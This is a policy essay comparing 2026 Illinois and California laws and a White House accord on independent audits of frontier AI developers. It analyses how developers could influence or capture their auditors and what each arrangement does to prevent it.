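Illinois passed the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. From 2028, they must also hire a third party every year to audit whether they have complied with the framework and the act's other requirements.

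California took a different approach in two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September. The first creates a public register of AI auditors, and from 2029 nobody may carry out an audit of AI controls needed to comply with state law without registering (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Under the second, the state will designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, though developers don't have to use them (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026).

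On 29 September, President Trump and the heads or founders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. According to *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026), each company commits to set up internal controls, have an internal team check them, work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and designate an independent board committee to receive the reports.

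The table compares the four arrangements as they stood in early October 2026.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed, audits from 2028 | Signed, registration compulsory from 2029 | Signed, state must set criteria by 2028, use is voluntary | Signed, voluntary |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | Not specified, but the auditor must be registered | Not specified, but the state designates qualified organisations | Not specified |
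| Who pays? | The developer, but not according to the result | Not specified, "reasonable compensation" allowed | The developer may pay market rates, but not according to the result | Not specified |
| Who receives the report? | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy and sends it to the state | The audited company | Not specified for individual assessments | A committee of the company's board |
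| Who checks the auditor? | Not specified | A state agency, after a complaint (the accountancy board investigates accountants) | The same state agency | The board committee |
| What does a false report cost the auditor? | No penalty in the Act | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General | Possible loss of designation | Not specified |

Illinois requires audits of frontier developers but doesn't regulate the auditors beyond requiring them to be competent and to list any conflicts of interest in the report. They don't need accreditation, which was compulsory in all six of the schemes Raji and colleagues studied where the audited company pays. California regulates auditors but doesn't require frontier developers to be audited. Its register can't readily fill the gap in Illinois, because it opens up to a year after the Illinois audits begin and appears to cover only audits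 for compliance with California's own laws.

More rules may follow. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told MLex (2026) that California's laws were a first step towards audit requirements. Members of Congress introduced a federal bill in July.

### Reports that pass through the agent

In Tirole's model the supervisor reports directly to the principal, but in Illinois the auditor's report goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes and justifies the cuts. The state can request the report, but only with these redactions. The developer must keep the full version, but the Act gives the state no explicit right to read it.

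Illinois developers also write the framework against which the auditor judges them. A vague framework is easier to satisfy than a detailed one, so a developer could get some of what a bribe would buy without colluding with the auditor. The Act limits this by listing the subjects every framework must cover, but it lets developers set their own risk thresholds.

The Act's penalties fall on the developer, which can be liable for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Violations include skipping the audit, breaking its own framework and making a misleading statement about its compliance. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue. Fines this small give a developer little reason to corrupt an auditor, but a bad report could also lose it customers or delay a product. An auditor who knowingly signs a false report might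 still be liable under other laws, which the Act leaves in place.

Under the accord, the report stays inside the company. This could work well if the directors want to know whether their engineers are following the rules, because the board is then a principal with its own auditor. It protects the public less if the directors would rather not delay a profitable model. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method.

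Two of the signatories had already gone further. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit Anthropic to hosting embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who works inside a company can see things that an annual visitor would miss. But Tirole's argument about long relationships also applies to embedded evaluators, and Raji and colleagues cite a study in which credit-rating teams were less accurate when they dealt directly with clients. An evaluator's independence depends largely on whether the company can end the placement after a critical report.

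### What a developer can offer besides cash

Illinois law and SB 813's criteria for designation both rule out fees that depend on the audit's result. This prevents the simplest deal, a bonus for a clean report, but a developer can still offer other things that an auditor might want.

Illinois requires an audit every year, and the developer can hire a different auditor each time. None of the four arrangements requires rotation or limits a company's freedom to drop an auditor after a bad report. Even an auditor whose fee is fixed regardless of its findings can therefore lose the next year's work by reporting problems.

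Illinois bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, but doesn't define "financial interest", so it isn't clear whether an auditor could also consult for the developer. AB 1405 more specifically bars auditors from evaluating systems or controls they helped design or run, and from having any relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. It doesn't ban other paid services outright, but the oversight board that Raji and colleagues propose could.

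Organisations that test AI often also do research on it, and may value early or unusually deep access to an unreleased model. The developer gives up little by granting this access, so the auditor may value the favour more than the developer does, as with the quiet workshop in Tirole's account. Such a favour is also hard to distinguish from good cooperation. The Illinois Act guarantees auditors the material they reasonably need for the audit, which makes it harder for a developer to punish an auditor by withholding documents, but it does not cover access for other purposes. SB 813 includes a criterion that an organisation must not depend operationally on the company it assesses, which might cover an evaluator that could not do its research without that company's models.

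An auditor may hope to work for the developer one day, like the officials in Tirole's account whom defence contractors hired. Earlier versions of AB 1405 would have banned auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bans them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit. It is stricter about moves in the other direction, barring people from auditing a former employer for 12 months if they had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. The Illinois Act has no specific rule on either kind of move.

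AB 1405 bars an auditor from retaliating against employees who report misconduct to the state, such as a colleague softening a finding. This makes a hidden deal riskier, although the law offers no reward for reporting.

### How much a clean report is worth

The history of SB 813 shows how a law can change what a developer gains from a favourable audit. An early version would have given developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage if an approved organisation had certified their model. A later draft weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. In the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but does not decide it.

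Suppose a developer faces a 10% chance of losing a claim for 500 million. A certificate that defeats the claim is worth 50 million on average, far more than an auditor is likely to earn from the work. If the certificate only lowers the chance of losing to 8%, it is worth 10 million. The final version therefore gives developers less reason to buy a lenient assessment, but also less reason to pay for an honest one, which is a drawback in a voluntary scheme.

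### The case for letting developers pay

Probably few organisations can audit a frontier developer competently. Gujarat's regulator could assign auditors at random because it had many to choose from, but a random choice between two firms offers little protection against collusion. Long cooling-off periods might make the shortage worse, because many of the people who understand these systems best have worked for the companies that build them. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that organisations could combine their expertise through subcontracting or consortia.

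According to Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that AB 1405 was premature because there were no objective standards for judging AI auditors, and that registering auditors without such standards would lead to inconsistent audits and create distrust. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition testified in favour of the bill and compared AI audits to financial audits, without which he said businesses would not work. Companies pay their own financial auditors, so the comparison supports developer-paid audits as well as registration. But financial auditors also need accreditation, rotate their lead partners and face inspection by an oversight board.

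Public auditors can fail too. Raji and colleagues report that the National Institute of Standards and Technology tested facial recognition software for years before measuring how its accuracy differed between demographic groups, and did so only after outside researchers drew attention to the problem. The Food and Drug Administration has largely relied on companies' own benchmarks to assess medical devices that use AI. Replacing a well-informed private auditor with an official who lacks staff or expertise could make reports more independent but less accurate.

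Developers also have good reason to want auditors they trust, since an auditor may need to see unreleased models and security arrangements that a rival or a hostile government would like to steal. However, Illinois already lets developers insist that auditors read documents on the premises and take no copies, and the same precautions would work with an auditor chosen by the state.

The reputation argument is that auditors have too much to lose by signing false reports. This deterrent is stronger for auditors with more clients. Suppose an auditor earns the same profit from each of six developers. An honest but unfavorable report loses it one client, while a false clean report loses it all six if the truth comes out. Honesty is then more profitable if the chance of exposure is above one in six. That threshold falls to one in 20 with 20 clients and rises to one in two with only two.

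Even this assumes that the other developers don't mind a strict auditor. If one of the other five also leaves after the bad report, the chance of exposure needed to keep the auditor honest doubles to one in three. Reputation is probably weaker protection here than in ordinary accounting, because the frontier AI industry has few companies and many breaches of a safety framework may never cause a visible accident. The threat of removal from California's register would add protection, because an auditor caught lying would lose the right to do this work in the state even if its clients wanted to stay.

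Most of these arguments are about who does the audit or who sees the documents, and only partly about who pays. Developers can fund audits without choosing the auditor or paying them directly. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering the Act, and legislators could extend that levy to cover the audits.
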